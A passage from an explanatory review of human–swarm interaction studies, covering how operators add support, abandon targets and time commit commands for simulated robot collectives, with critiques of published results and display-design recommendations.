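| Sending a decide command that the interface rejects for lack of support | Under-checking | Support fell just before the command |
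| Investigating a target that another collective is about to occupy | Under-checking | A deliberate attempt to get there first |
| Not clicking on a collective or its targets before it commits to a poor one | Under-checking | The operator was watching without clicking |

Suppose an operator opens Target 9's window three times in 20 seconds and sees 41, 42 and 42 supporters. One investigate command would add ten, so a change of one is unlikely to affect what the operator does next. The repeated checking probably did harm if Collective III committed to a target worth 0.7 during those 20 seconds while one worth 1.0 was on the map, but probably did none if the other three collectives were all heading for their best targets.

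To make these judgements, an evaluator also needs a record of the number each window showed. Evaluators should compare operators only on decisions of similar difficulty made with the same decision procedure.

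## Steering a collective and showing what a command will do

Looking up a target's support helps the operator only if it leads to a better command. The operator can send only investigate and abandon commands until a target has enough support for a decide command. To send either one, the operator picks it from a menu, clicks a collective and a target, and presses a commit button.

### Adding support

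The log marks an investigate command with a dot that stays green until ten uncommitted members in the hub have acknowledged the command. This can take a while, because few members are in the hub at any moment and some of those already favour a target.

Suppose Target 4, worth 0.7 and 150 m away, has 40 supporters, while Target 9, worth 1.0 and 350 m away, has 10. Recruitment strength divided by trip time, the rough measure used earlier, gives the number of supporters that Target 9 needs to recruit as fast as Target 4:

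- Original model: 40 × (0.7 / 1.0) × (42 / 18) ≈ 65
- Bias-reducing model: 40 × (0.7 / 1.0) = 28

The operator would have to send six investigate commands with the original model but only two with the bias-reducing one. For every ten supporters Target 4 gains while the operator waits, Target 9 needs about 16 more with the original model and 7 more with the bias-reducing model.

### Ruling a target out

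An abandon command also works only through the hub, so supporters in flight receive it when they return. The command is useful when a collective is about to choose a poor target close to the hub, or when two collectives are heading for the same place.

Its weakness is that the freed members may not join the target the operator prefers. In the example below, they split between the remaining targets in proportion to the support each already has.

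| Supporters | Target 4 (worth 0.7) | Target 6 (worth 0.8) | Target 9 (worth 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| After abandoning Target 4 | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| After three investigate commands for Target 9 | 45 | 30 | 45 |

Abandoning Target 4 leaves Target 9 still 30 supporters behind the leader and raises Target 6 to 60 supporters, the 30% level at which members may start to commit. Three investigate commands bring Target 9 level with the leader.

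Abandoning the wrong target is also harder to reverse than investigating the wrong one. One investigate command for the wrong target moves 5% of the collective, and supporters of better targets can still win those members back. Abandoning the wrong target removes it from the decision until the operator notices and cancels the command. Even then its supporters don't return, so a target that had 40 supporters would need four investigate commands to recover. An operator who isn't sure which target is best should therefore usually add support for one rather than abandon another, unless a clearly poor target is close to the threshold and there is no time to build up a rival.

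The experimental evidence for this advice is thin, so the case for adding support depends mainly on how the commands work. Roundtree and colleagues concluded that investigate commands were part of the most successful strategy. With group symbols and the bias-reducing model, operators who sent more of them succeeded somewhat more often on hard decisions (a correlation of 0.20). Abandon commands correlated negatively with success in one condition (−0.19) and positively in another (0.20). The negative result came from 194 easy decisions in which operators sent only about ten abandon commands.

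### Commands per decision

Roundtree and colleagues report these averages:

| Display and model | Difficulty | Investigate | Abandon | Decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual robots, bias-reducing | Easy | 2.06 | 0.05 | 0.38 |
| | Hard | 2.15 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Group symbols, bias-reducing | Easy | 1.53 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| | Hard | 2.06 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Individual robots, operator-dependent | Easy | 8.09 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
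| | Hard | 9.64 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Group symbols, operator-dependent | Easy | 4.23 | 0.16 | 1.03 |
| | Hard | 5.47 | 0.19 | 1.04 |

Operators used the original model only with group symbols. Its published command rates are per minute, and multiplying them by the average decision time gives about 1.3 investigate, 0.06 abandon and 0.3 decide commands per decision.

When operators used the operator-dependent model with a map of individual robots, they sent more than six investigate commands, the most a target should need. Some may have spread their commands over several targets. Others may have kept adding support because nothing on that map marks the 30% point.

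After each trial, operators rated each command's effectiveness from 1 to 7. With group symbols and the bias-reducing model, they rated abandon 6.2 and investigate only 4.8, although they sent about 20 times as many investigate commands. An abandon command has an obvious effect, whereas the ten extra supporters from an investigate command barely change the shade of a symbol. Operators who saw every robot rated abandon only 4.8, perhaps because they could still see drones flying to targets they had ruled out.

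### Abandoning the best target

The most serious error with these commands is abandoning the best target. With the operator-dependent model, the best target made up 19% of abandoned targets on the individual-robot display and 21% on the group-symbol display, well below the 32% and 44% for the bias-reducing model.

The higher percentages are based on very few abandon commands. Each display had 336 decisions with the bias-reducing model, so the averages above imply about 34 abandon commands with individual robots and 30 with group symbols, or roughly one per operator. About 11 and 13 of these, respectively, would have been commands to abandon the best target.

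The true numbers may be higher, because the count of interventions conflicts with the count of abandon commands, as noted earlier. At 1.5 and 2.2 interventions per operator, the totals would be at least 42 and 62. The spread of the results fits these higher totals better. If each operator had abandoned only one target, every score would be 0 or 100% and the standard deviation would be nearly 50 points, but the reported values are 30 and 32. With the higher totals, operators would have abandoned the best target about 14 times with individual robots and 27 times with group symbols. Either way, the difference between 32% and 44% could easily be due to chance.

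The size of both shares is more surprising, since a person who abandoned one of four targets at random would abandon the best one 25% of the time. Operators may have given some of these commands to keep two collectives apart, because the best target is the most likely to attract both. The published figures don't separate these cases from mistakes.

Roundtree and colleagues suggest other causes for the real mistakes besides the smaller green area on the group-symbol display. Operators may have lost track of one collective while watching another or answering a probe question. Users of the individual-robot display often confused the Roman numerals of collectives with the numbers of targets, so someone thinking about Collective III might click Target 3.

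The consequences of wrongly abandoning the best target probably differed between displays. With group symbols, 39 of the 336 decisions missed the best target. If every wrong abandon command led to a failure, these commands could explain between a third and two-thirds of those failures. With individual robots, they could explain at most a sixth of the 84 failures. Preventing this error would not have closed the gap in success between the displays.

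### Repeated abandon commands

Operators sometimes sent a needless second abandon command for the same target. Roundtree and colleagues report how often abandon commands exceeded abandoned targets:

| | Individual robots | Group symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-reducing, easy | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Bias-reducing, hard | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Operator-dependent, easy | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Operator-dependent, hard | 13.3% | 10.9% |

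Some repeats were probably slips. Others may have been attempts to bring a target's reported support down to zero, which the stray drones described earlier could prevent. Ordinary travel can also keep support above zero for a short time after a command has worked, because a supporter that has just left for a target 350 m away won't be back for 42 seconds.

The log showed that the command was still in force, but only with a green dot in a corner of the screen. Operators repeated commands most often on hard decisions with the operator-dependent model. These decisions took more than six minutes on average, so operators had more time to doubt.

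### Two redesigned displays

Bhagat Smith and colleagues tried to fix these problems with two new versions of the group-symbol display, called Simple and Informed. Both replace the hub's four quadrants with a vertical progress bar. The yellow part shows the percentage of members favouring the most popular target, whose number appears at the lower left. A dotted line marks 50%, the point at which members begin to commit in this version of the task, and an orange part grows as they do.

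Both displays also put a red X over an abandoned target, which previously had only a red outline, and split the command log into two panes. Before the operator sends a command, they preview its likely effect over the next minute or more:

- *Simple* shows a check mark if the effect should be good, a dash if it should be neutral and a "not" sign if it should be bad.
- *Informed* adds a blue bar to the hub for the likelihood that the collective will choose the highest-valued target it knows of, along with that target's number. Arrows show whether a command would raise or lower the yellow and blue bars, and light shading shows by how much.

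### How the preview works

The software produces the preview by applying simple rules to the current state of the collective, without simulating the members' behaviour. For Simple, it checks how the command affects the highest- and lowest-valued targets. Abandoning the lowest-valued target, for example, leaves fewer options and frees members to support better ones.

For Informed, the software assumes that an investigate command adds 20 supporters. The yellow bar rises if the command is for the most popular target, and the blue bar rises if it is for the highest-valued one. For an abandon command, the software gives the freed members to the other targets in proportion to their current support:

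new support for target *j* = *S*<sub>*j*</sub> + *S*<sub>*a*</sub> × *S*<sub>*j*</sub> / (*S*<sub>total</sub> − *S*<sub>*a*</sub>)

Here *S*<sub>*j*</sub> is the current support for target *j*, *S*<sub>*a*</sub> is the support for the abandoned target, and *S*<sub>total</sub> is the combined support for all targets. In the earlier example, abandoning Target 4 freed 45 members, and by the same rule Target 6 got 45 × 30/45 = 30 of them.

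The rule leaves out much of what determines the actual outcome. Freed members first become uncommitted, and some go exploring. Those that stay in the hub are more likely to join a high-value target than a low-value one with the same support. Distance also affects the outcome, and support has changed by the time a command takes effect. Bhagat Smith and colleagues give no formula for the likelihood bar and did not measure how often the previews were right. They acknowledge that such predictions may have been inaccurate.

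### Results of the redesign

The table sets both new displays beside the older data for group symbols with the bias-reducing model.

| | Earlier group symbols | Simple | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all decisions | 88.4% | 89.0% | 89.7% |
| Success, easy | 94.4% | 96.9% | 91.8% |
| Success, hard | 81.4% | 81.0% | 87.5% |
| Average value of chosen target | 92.1 | 95.4 | 96.0 |
| Decision time (minutes) | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
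| Commands per decision | 2.6 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Abandon commands per decision | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Best target's share of abandonments | 43.6% | 6.9% | 13.2% |
| Repeated abandon commands | 2.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Right-clicks on targets | 82.4 | 12.5 | 11.2 |
| Right-clicks on hubs | 30.6 | 37.7 | 27.5 |
| Probe accuracy | 89.9% | 63.8% | 64.4% |

The average command counts exclude decisions in which the operator sent no commands. Including those decisions lowers the totals to about 2.4, 3.9 and 4.8, but operators were still much more active with the new displays. If an investigate command really moved 20 members in 2024 and 10 before, operators' influence grew more than the number of commands did.

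All this activity barely changed the success rate. Because the 2024 task was harder, matching the old success rate could be an improvement. But none of the new operators used the earlier display, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Two other apparent gains are doubtful. Bhagat Smith and colleagues report that success varied less with the new displays, but the older figure is the spread of single decisions, each scored 0 or 100%. An average over several decisions varies less even if nobody has improved. The average value of chosen targets also rose, but this may be because the best targets in the earlier experiment could disappear before a collective made its second decision. The value lost per decision would have been a fairer measure.

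### Fewer mistakes, or more good commands?

The fall in the best target's share of abandonments is also less impressive than it looks, because operators abandoned about ten times as many targets with the new displays, mostly poor ones. The share would have fallen even if they had wrongly abandoned the best target as often as before.

By a rough count, operators using the earlier display abandoned the best target between 4 and 8 times per 100 decisions, depending on which total is right. The published averages imply about 6 times with Simple and about 15 with Informed. The Informed estimate is probably too high, because only about 10 in 100 decisions missed the best target and operators almost never cancelled an abandon command. The share is an average across operators, so someone who abandoned one target counts as much as someone who abandoned ten. Even so, there is no good evidence that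 the new displays made this mistake rarer per decision. They did encourage operators to rule out poor targets, which was one of the aims.

The evidence on repeated commands is more convincing. Operators using Simple sent hundreds of abandon commands and never repeated one for the same target. A red X on the map is hard to miss, and it makes a small leftover number in a window much less worrying. The two-pane log may also have helped.

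Right-clicks on targets fell, but by less than they appear to in the table. The overall value for each new display is the mean of its easy and hard parts, so the new figures are averages for one trial part of six to eight decisions. That works out to 1.4 to 2.1 clicks per decision. Roundtree and colleagues report 3.1 per decision for the earlier display, which would make the fall between a third and a half. However, if the 82.4 clicks all came from one trial of twelve decisions, the earlier rate was 6.9 and the fall was 70 to 80%.

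Right-clicks on hubs did not fall, even though the progress bar was meant to replace the hub's window. Operators clicked on hubs about as often in one part of a trial as earlier operators had in a whole trial or more. Operators may still have wanted exact numbers before sending a command, particularly with Simple, which has no likelihood bar.

### Why lower probe scores don't prove lower awareness

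Probe accuracy fell from 90% to about 64%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Bhagat Smith and colleagues made some of the questions harder. For example, they replaced "Is Site 16 likely to be selected by Swarm III?" with a question about which swarm could select the best site faster by investigating Site 16. To answer the new question, the operator has to compare several collectives and predict the effect of a command, rather than give a yes or no about one collective.

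Guessing also became less useful. If an operator knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing correctly, then

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*

An operator who knows 80% of the answers scores 90% on yes-or-no questions, where *g* is 0.5, but 85% on questions with four possible answers. Guessing therefore explains only part of the drop. The rest could come from harder questions, a harder task, different participants or less time to answer because operators were sending more commands.

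Awareness may really have fallen too. Operators had fewer target windows open, so they saw fewer exact figures, and someone who trusts a check mark has less reason to work out why a command is good. To test this, researchers would have to ask the same questions on all three displays, with the same task and randomly assigned operators.

### A symbol or a forecast

Informed gives more information than Simple, but the same operators did not get clearly better results with it. Their success rate was 6.5 percentage points higher on hard decisions and 5.1 points lower on easy ones, and neither difference was statistically significant.

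Bhagat Smith and colleagues did find a few significant differences. On hard decisions, operators using Informed chose slightly more valuable targets (97.0 against 95.9), but more of their abandonments were of the best target (14.3% against 6.5%). Operators also left-clicked hubs more often with Informed. The paper reports 20 measures, each for easy, hard and all decisions, so if the researchers tested them all, about three significant differences could be due to chance.

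The results may be similar partly because both previews use much the same rules. Showing a weak forecast in more detail doesn't make it more accurate. The arrows are also harder to interpret, because a command can raise the yellow bar while lowering the blue one. In that case support is growing for a target that isn't the best, and the operator has to work out that this is a bad result. With Simple, the software makes that judgement, which is quicker for the operator but risky if the software is wrong.

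Both displays have the progress bar, the red X and the new log, so comparing them can't show how much having a preview helps. Measuring that would require a third version with the same hub and target symbols but no preview.

### Rules for designing commands

The interface should make it easier to add support for a target than to rule one out. It could ask for confirmation when an operator tries to abandon the highest-valued target in range, and show whether another collective is already heading there. On the earlier group-symbol display, this warning would have appeared at most about once per operator over twelve decisions. If every abandon command required confirmation, operators would soon click through without reading.

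The interface should have a separate command for keeping two collectives from choosing the same target. The operator could reserve Target 9 for Collective I, and the interface would stop other collectives from choosing it. If Collective I moved elsewhere, the reservation would end automatically. Operators would then need the abandon command only for poor targets, which would make logs much easier to interpret.

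Operators should be able to undo a command where they notice the mistake. To cancel an abandon command on the earlier displays, they had to find it in the log, select it and press another button. Clicking the red X would be quicker. Cancelling only makes the target available again, so the interface should also show how many supporters the target has lost and offer the investigate commands needed to replace them. Operators could not cancel investigate commands. A better interface would let them withdraw a command from any members that had not yet acknowledged it.

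Limits on repeating a command should depend on the command. The interface should reject a second abandon command for the same target and show that the first is still in force. Repeating an investigate command is often sensible, but the operator needs to know what the last one did. A label such as "6 of 10 members reached" would help, and the interface could warn when commands already on their way are enough to take the target to 30%. Roundtree and colleagues suggest leaving the target selected after a command so that repeating it takes fewer clicks. This suits investigate commands, but the interface should clear the selection after an abandon command to prevent accidents.

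Collectives should have letters and targets numbers, as Roundtree and colleagues also recommend, so that nobody confuses Collective III with Target 3.

Designers should test a preview before giving it to operators. They can run the simulation thousands of times, record what the preview predicts for each command, and compare the prediction with the collective's actual support a minute later. Operators can reasonably rely on a check mark that is right 95% of the time, but if it is right only 60% of the time, the display should show just the current state. Designers should also test previews separately on hard decisions, where rules that ignore distance are most likely to fail and operators most need help.

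## Choosing when to commit a collective to a target

A decide command ends the deliberation, and the operator can't undo it. Once a target has 30% support, the operator can send the command, wait, or build up support for a different target. With the bias-reducing model, the operator has these options only until about half the members support one target, because the collective then moves to that target without a command. Waiting therefore means accepting the leading target unless something changes first. With the operator-dependent model, the collective stays where it is until it receives a command, so the operator can wait without losing these options, but the move is delayed.

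### What the command changes

If one target is far ahead, a decide command mostly saves time and frees the operator to stop watching that collective.

The decide command matters more when two targets have similar support. Suppose Target 4, worth 0.7, has 70 supporters and Target 9, worth 1.0, has 62. Both have more than 30% support, so the operator can issue the command for either. Issuing it for Target 9 can let the better target win despite having fewer supporters, but Target 4's supporters may be committing at the same time, so a delay of a few seconds could affect the outcome.

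Roundtree and colleagues counted the decide commands and measured the commit-to-decide gap, the time between a collective reaching the committed state and the operator issuing the command.

| | Individual robots, bias-reducing | Group symbols, bias-reducing | Individual robots, operator-dependent | Group symbols, operator-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide commands per decision | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
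| Gap, all decisions (minutes) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Gap, easy (minutes) | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Gap, hard (minutes) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With the bias-reducing model, operators left more than 60% of the decisions to the collective when they used the individual-robot display and about half when they used the group-symbol display.

When operators did send the decide command, they usually chose well. Bhagat Smith and colleagues scored each command 100% if it was for the best target, 66% for the second best, 33% for the third and 0% for the worst. On the earlier group-symbol display, the average score was 96.9% overall and 94.8% on hard decisions. The average for hard decisions means that between about 5% and 15% of those commands were mistakes, depending on whether every mistake was the worst target or the second best.

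Between 85% and 95% of the decide commands on hard decisions were therefore for the best target. Since 81% of all hard decisions succeeded and operators sent the command in roughly 44% of them, decisions without the command must have succeeded about 71 to 79% of the time. The command may not have caused this difference. Operators probably sent it when the best target was already ahead, and held back when the collective was moving toward a target they didn't like.

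With the two redesigned displays, operators sent decide commands more often, and their scores were slightly lower (94.7% with Simple and 93.7% with Informed). They may have been less selective, but their task was also harder.

### What the gap can show

The average gap was between 34 and 41 seconds in all four conditions. Roundtree and colleagues treat it as a sign of how well operators predicted that a collective was about to move, and they say the group-symbol display helped operators decide soon after a collective committed. But they found no significant difference between the displays. The gap was significantly shorter with the operator-dependent model, but only by about five seconds, which practice could explain.

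With the bias-reducing model, the gap exists only if the operator sent a command before the collective moved. Suppose a collective takes 60 seconds to go from 30% to 50% support, and four operators would respond after 20, 40, 70 and 90 seconds. The log would contain only the first two responses, which average 30 seconds, although the average of all four is 55. The data therefore omit the slowest operators, and omit more of them when the collective moves faster.

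This makes it hard to tell why the gap grew with difficulty. On the group-symbol display with the bias-reducing model, it grew from 34 seconds on easy decisions to 47 on hard ones, but hard decisions also took longer overall, and the gap was about 17% of the decision time in both cases. Operators may have hesitated more on hard decisions. Alternatively, support may have grown more slowly, which would have given operators more time to send a command, so that more of the late ones were logged.

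The operator-dependent model doesn't have this problem because its collectives never move before the operator's command, so its gap of 34 to 36 seconds is a real delay. Operators may have spent much of that time on other collectives. On the group-symbol display, they sent about six commands per decision, and each decision took 5.3 minutes. With four collectives deliberating at once, that is about one command every 13 seconds, so an operator could send two or three commands to other collectives during a 34-second gap.

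A short gap may mean that the operator had compared the targets in advance and was ready to act, but it may also mean that the operator was impatient or had learned to press the button whenever the blue outline appears. To tell these apart, an evaluator should look at what else was on the map. A skilled operator should be quick when the leading target is clearly the best and slower when a better one is catching up, while someone acting from habit would be equally quick in both cases.

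Evaluators should also include the decisions in which the collective moved before the operator committed it. Suppose 100 collectives reach 30% support. In the next 20 seconds, operators commit 30 and another 10 move by themselves, leaving 60. If operators commit 15 of those 60 in the following 20 seconds, the commitment rate has fallen from 30% to 25%. This method, called survival analysis, calculates the rate only among collectives that are still waiting, so it uses data from every decision, including those that ended without a command.

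### Speed against accuracy

Roundtree and colleagues also compared decision time with success. The table gives the correlations they report, and a dash means that they report none.

| | All decisions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual robots, bias-reducing | −0.27 | −0.42 | – |
| Group symbols, bias-reducing | −0.11 | −0.18 | 0.18 |
| Individual robots, operator-dependent | – | – | 0.32 |
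| Group symbols, operator-dependent | – | – | 0.25 |

Longer decisions were associated with less success on easy problems and more success on hard ones. This association may not justify telling operators to decide quickly when the best target is near and take longer when it is far away.

However, distance alone could produce this pattern. Suppose every collective takes three minutes to settle on a near target and five minutes to settle on a far one, whatever the operator does. On easy decisions the best target is near, so correct choices take three minutes and wrong ones take five. On hard decisions the best target is far, so the times are reversed. Slow decisions then look worse on easy problems and better on hard ones, even though waiting made no difference to the outcome. The original model showed the same reversal when it ran without an operator, so the pattern doesn't depend on how long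 an operator waits.

The results for the operator-dependent model are somewhat better evidence that waiting helps. Its collectives can't rush to a nearby target, so an early decision is always the operator's choice. That operator may commit before any member has found the best target. However, a distant target takes longer to find and reach, and a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variation in success.

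Operators using Informed were faster and less accurate than Simple users on easy decisions, and slower and more accurate on hard ones. Bhagat Smith and colleagues also describe this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but a difference of a few seconds is unlikely to explain a gap of five or six percentage points in accuracy. Easy decisions took an average of 4.2 minutes with Informed and 4.3 with Simple, and hard ones took 4.5 minutes with both, after rounding.

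A simulation can directly test whether waiting to commit leads to a better choice of target. When an operator sends a decide command, the software can save the state of the collective and run it forward many times, with the command taking effect immediately, after 30 seconds or after a minute. Comparing the average value of the chosen targets would show how the delay affected the choice in that situation. In an experiment with people, the interface could delay a random selection of decide commands by 30 seconds and let the operator change them during the delay.

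### What a minute of waiting is worth

An operator can make a rough version of this calculation. Suppose the best target found so far is worth 85 points and there is a 30% chance that members will find one worth 95 within the next minute. If the operator could certainly switch to it, the expected gain from waiting is 0.3 × 10 = 3 points. Waiting makes sense if a minute's delay would lose fewer than 3 points.

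With a collective that decides by itself, switching is far from certain. The leading target keeps gaining support during the wait, and the collective may move before the new target has enough supporters. A fuller formula is

value of waiting = *p* × *s* × *g* − *c*

where *p* is the chance of finding a better target, *s* is the chance of switching to it in time, *g* is the gain in value and *c* is the cost of the delay. If the operator would manage the switch only half the time and a minute costs 1 point, waiting is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 0.5 points. At a cost of 2 points, the operator should commit at once.

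The chance of finding something better also falls as the search goes on. Suppose the operator thinks there is a 50% chance that an undiscovered better target is in range, and that members would find such a target with a 60% chance in any given minute. The chance of a discovery in the first minute is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If the minute passes without one, it becomes less likely that the target exists:

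0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

The chance of a discovery in the second minute is then 0.29 × 0.6, or about 17%, and in the third minute it is about 8%. If a discovery gains 10 points and the collective is certain to switch, the expected gains from the three minutes are 3.0, 1.7 and 0.8 points. If each minute of waiting loses 2 points, the operator should wait one minute and then commit.

The figures for a real decision depend on how much of the search area the members have covered. In the target-selection task, members find distant targets more slowly, so a better target is more likely to remain undiscovered when an early map shows only nearby targets than when it shows several at different distances. An operator who knows that each collective starts with four targets in range but sees only three also has a good reason to wait, unless one of the three is already close to the maximum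 value.

Waiting can also improve the estimates for targets already on the map. Each drone judges a target's value with an error of about 10%. If the errors are independent and the software averages them, two visits reduce the error to about 7% and 16 visits to 2.5%. After two visits to each of two targets, the error in the difference between them is about 10%, so an operator can't reliably tell a target worth 0.9 from one worth 1.0. After 16 visits each, that error is about 3.5%. A new target that looks slightly better than the current best is therefore worth visiting again before the operator commits to it.

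### When a swarm responds better later

Waiting can bring new information, and in some swarms it also helps because the robots are still adjusting to the previous command. Walker and colleagues introduced the term neglect benevolence for this property. It differs from high neglect tolerance in that the swarm does better when left alone, rather than merely coping.

For a swarm that has to change from one goal to another, the idea can be written as

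*T*(*t*) = *t* + *r*(*t*)

Here *t* is how long the operator waits before sending the new goal, *r*(*t*) is the time the swarm then needs to reach it, and *T*(*t*) is the total time. Neglect benevolence occurs if some wait gives a shorter total time than no wait. Each extra second of waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces *r*(*t*) by more than a second.

An example with a single robot shows how this can happen. Suppose the robot's speed in metres per second always equals its distance in metres from its current goal. It starts 10 m from the old goal, and the new goal is halfway between the robot and the old one.

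- If the operator changes the goal immediately, the robot starts at 5 m/s and slows down as it approaches. It takes 3.9 seconds to get within 10 cm.
- If the operator waits 0.7 seconds, the robot starts at 10 m/s and is already at the halfway point when the new goal takes effect. The total is 0.7 seconds.
- If the operator waits two seconds, the robot has overshot by about 3.6 m and has to come back. The total is 5.6 seconds.

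The best time to commit a collective to a target is between the earliest and latest possible moments, and missing it by a little over a second is worse than committing immediately.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, formally defined the property and proved that it occurs in a class of mathematical models called linear dynamical systems, which includes this example. They also developed an algorithm that calculates the best time for the input, and applied it to swarms changing formation. They argue that people have a limited ability to estimate this time and that software could help. A student poster of the same title from the same project (Thome, 2014) describes a demonstration with TurtleBots, small wheeled research robots.

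People can get better at timing their commands with practice. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) asked people to redirect a swarm from one shape to another and compared their timing with the calculated optimum. Participants learned to approximate the optimum, and displays that showed the swarm's level of agreement could improve their performance. In a review of swarm displays, Roundtree and colleagues report that operators approached the best performance faster when the display used Gestalt principles, which concern how people see separate objects as a group, than when it showed only the robots' positions.

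Timing can affect where a swarm ends up as well as how fast it gets there. According to an announcement of Nagavalli's thesis defence at Carnegie Mellon University, the research showed that changing only the timing of some members' opinion updates can shift the point on which the whole swarm agrees. The demonstration used an adversarial setting, in which someone might exploit this effect. Later chapters present algorithms that automate the timing by choosing the order of a swarm's behaviours and how long each one lasts.

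### An experiment with delayed commands

In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) studied waiting in a search task. Twenty-one people guided 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m area containing 40 targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at the same time, so the swarm had to stay together.

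The operator's main command gave all the robots a direction. Each robot interpreted it with a large random error, then corrected its heading every two seconds by averaging it with its neighbours' headings. Suppose the operator orders a heading of 90 degrees and three neighbouring robots set off at 60, 95 and 115 degrees. If they can all detect one another, one round of averaging puts all three on 90. If the operator sends a new command before then, each robot gets a new error and the averaging has to start again.

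Another command kept the robots 1.5 to 3 m from their neighbours. This held the swarm together and spread it out enough to search well, but the extra movement made it harder for the robots to judge one another's headings. The operator had to choose between waiting for the headings to settle and tightening the formation early.

Everyone completed three missions in random order: one without delay, one with a 10-second delay in each direction, and one with the same delay and a predictive display.

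| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found, out of 40 | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Coverage of target-rich regions (m² per second) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Connectivity measures how well linked the swarm is, and it is zero when the swarm has split. With a delay, operators sent about a third fewer commands, and the swarm stayed better connected. Walker and colleagues interpret this as neglect benevolence, because operators who had to wait for one command's result gave the robots more time to settle before the next.

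The evidence supports only part of the idea. Being left alone for longer probably made the swarm more cohesive, but it also found 16% fewer targets. Any benefit from the enforced wait was smaller than the harm from steering with old information. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to limit how often operators can send commands without delaying what they see.

Operators dealt with the conflict between direction and cohesion in different ways. Some tightened the formation early and often, which increased coverage but made the swarm deviate more from the intended heading. Others let the headings settle, and in the group that tightened the formation least, 74% of direction commands led to agreement. Operators found about the same number of targets with either strategy, so a rule such as "always wait for the swarm to settle" would have been too simple even here.

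### Displays that look ahead

With a delay of 10 seconds each way, the operator sees the swarm as it was 10 seconds ago, and a command sent now will reach it in another 10. The predictive display accounted for both delays by drawing a lighter shadow of each robot where its heading and speed would take it 20 seconds after the displayed position.

The shadow predicted the swarm's movement only up to the moment when an earlier command would take effect. If the operator had sent a command three seconds earlier and it would arrive in seven more, the shadow showed the swarm 17 seconds after the displayed state, or seven seconds ahead of its actual state. This kept the prediction from continuing along a course the robots were about to leave.

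On average, the predictive display recovered about two-thirds of the targets and just over half of the coverage lost to delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the impediment, because results with it were not significantly different from those without delay. But with 21 people, a moderate difference could easily go undetected. The paper does not report a direct comparison with the ordinary display under delay, which would be the proper test of the predictive display's benefit.

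A delay would also shorten the time an operator has to send a decide command. Suppose a collective takes 40 seconds to go from 30% to 50% support. With a delay of 10 seconds each way, the operator sees 30% support 10 seconds late and has to send the command 10 seconds before support reaches 50%, which leaves 20 seconds instead of 40.

A predictive display for this task would have to forecast support instead of position, which is harder. A robot's position is easy to extrapolate when it moves in a straight line at constant speed, but support tends to grow faster as more members recruit others, until few uncommitted members are left. If a target's support rose from 20% to 25% in the last 10 seconds, linear extrapolation predicts 35% after another 20 seconds, but the real figure could be well above that. The display should show a range of predicted support and warn the operator when the upper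 end of that range reaches 50%.

### Letting an investigate command take effect

None of the target-selection experiments tested for neglect benevolence, but their investigate command has a delay of its own. The ten members it moves count as supporters as soon as they receive it. If they then behave like other recruits, they have to fly to the target and back before recruiting anyone.

With the bias-reducing model, the trip and the wait after it take about 60 seconds for a target worth 1.0. An operator who checks after 20 seconds sees the ten new supporters but none of the members they will recruit. Sending more commands at that point may be unnecessary if plenty of time remains.

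The same delay matters when another target is about to win. If that target's support climbs from 30% to 50% in 40 seconds, as in the example, the collective would move before the better target's new supporters had recruited anyone. The operator would have to get the better target to 50% first using only investigate commands, or make the collective abandon the leading target. Supporting a better target is much easier if the operator starts while the leading target is still below 30%.

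### What a deadline would change

The target-selection experiments set no time limit on individual decisions, but a rescue team may need a landing site before a storm arrives, and a good site is useless if the collective reaches it too late.

The table gives rough estimates of how many decisions would be finished within a five-minute deadline, based on the published averages and standard deviations of decision times for the group-symbol display. The estimates assume that decision times follow a normal distribution and that success doesn't depend on decision time.

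| | Finished in time | Finished in time and correct |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, bias-reducing | 91% | 86% |
| Easy, operator-dependent | 57% | 54% |
| Hard, bias-reducing | 61% | 50% |
| Hard, operator-dependent | 29% | 26% |

With a five-minute limit, the operator-dependent model would lose its lead in success and fall far behind. The estimates are probably too pessimistic, since operators who knew about a deadline would work faster. But on hard decisions, correct choices tended to take longer, so a deadline might remove more of them than estimated in the table.

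A deadline also tells the operator the latest time to commit:

latest command = deadline − flight time − time for the decision to spread − communication delay

Suppose the collective has to arrive at its target within five minutes. The flight to a target 350 m away takes 21 seconds. If the command takes 10 seconds to reach the collective and the decision needs another 60 seconds to spread through it, the operator has to send the command by 3 minutes 29 seconds. For a target 150 m away, the flight takes 9 seconds and the deadline is 3 minutes 41 seconds. The 60 seconds is a guess, and a designer should measure the actual time in simulation and use a cautious value.

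The system also needs a rule for when the operator misses that deadline. Hussein and colleagues warn that late human decisions can reduce a mission's performance when only the human can change how much autonomy the swarm has. A collective using the operator-dependent model could switch to the bias-reducing model shortly before the deadline, so that it chose a reasonable target instead of none. The display would have to show in advance when the switch will happen, or the operator might think there was still time to wait.

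An experiment could test all this by having each operator work with a three-minute limit, a five-minute limit and no limit, in random order. Late arrivals should score zero, and the experimenters should record whether operators choose worse targets, send more commands or neglect some collectives to save others.

### A procedure for committing

1. **Choose a favourite before any target reaches 30%.** Compare the values of the targets in range and check that no other collective is heading for the best one. If it is trailing, start sending investigate commands now.
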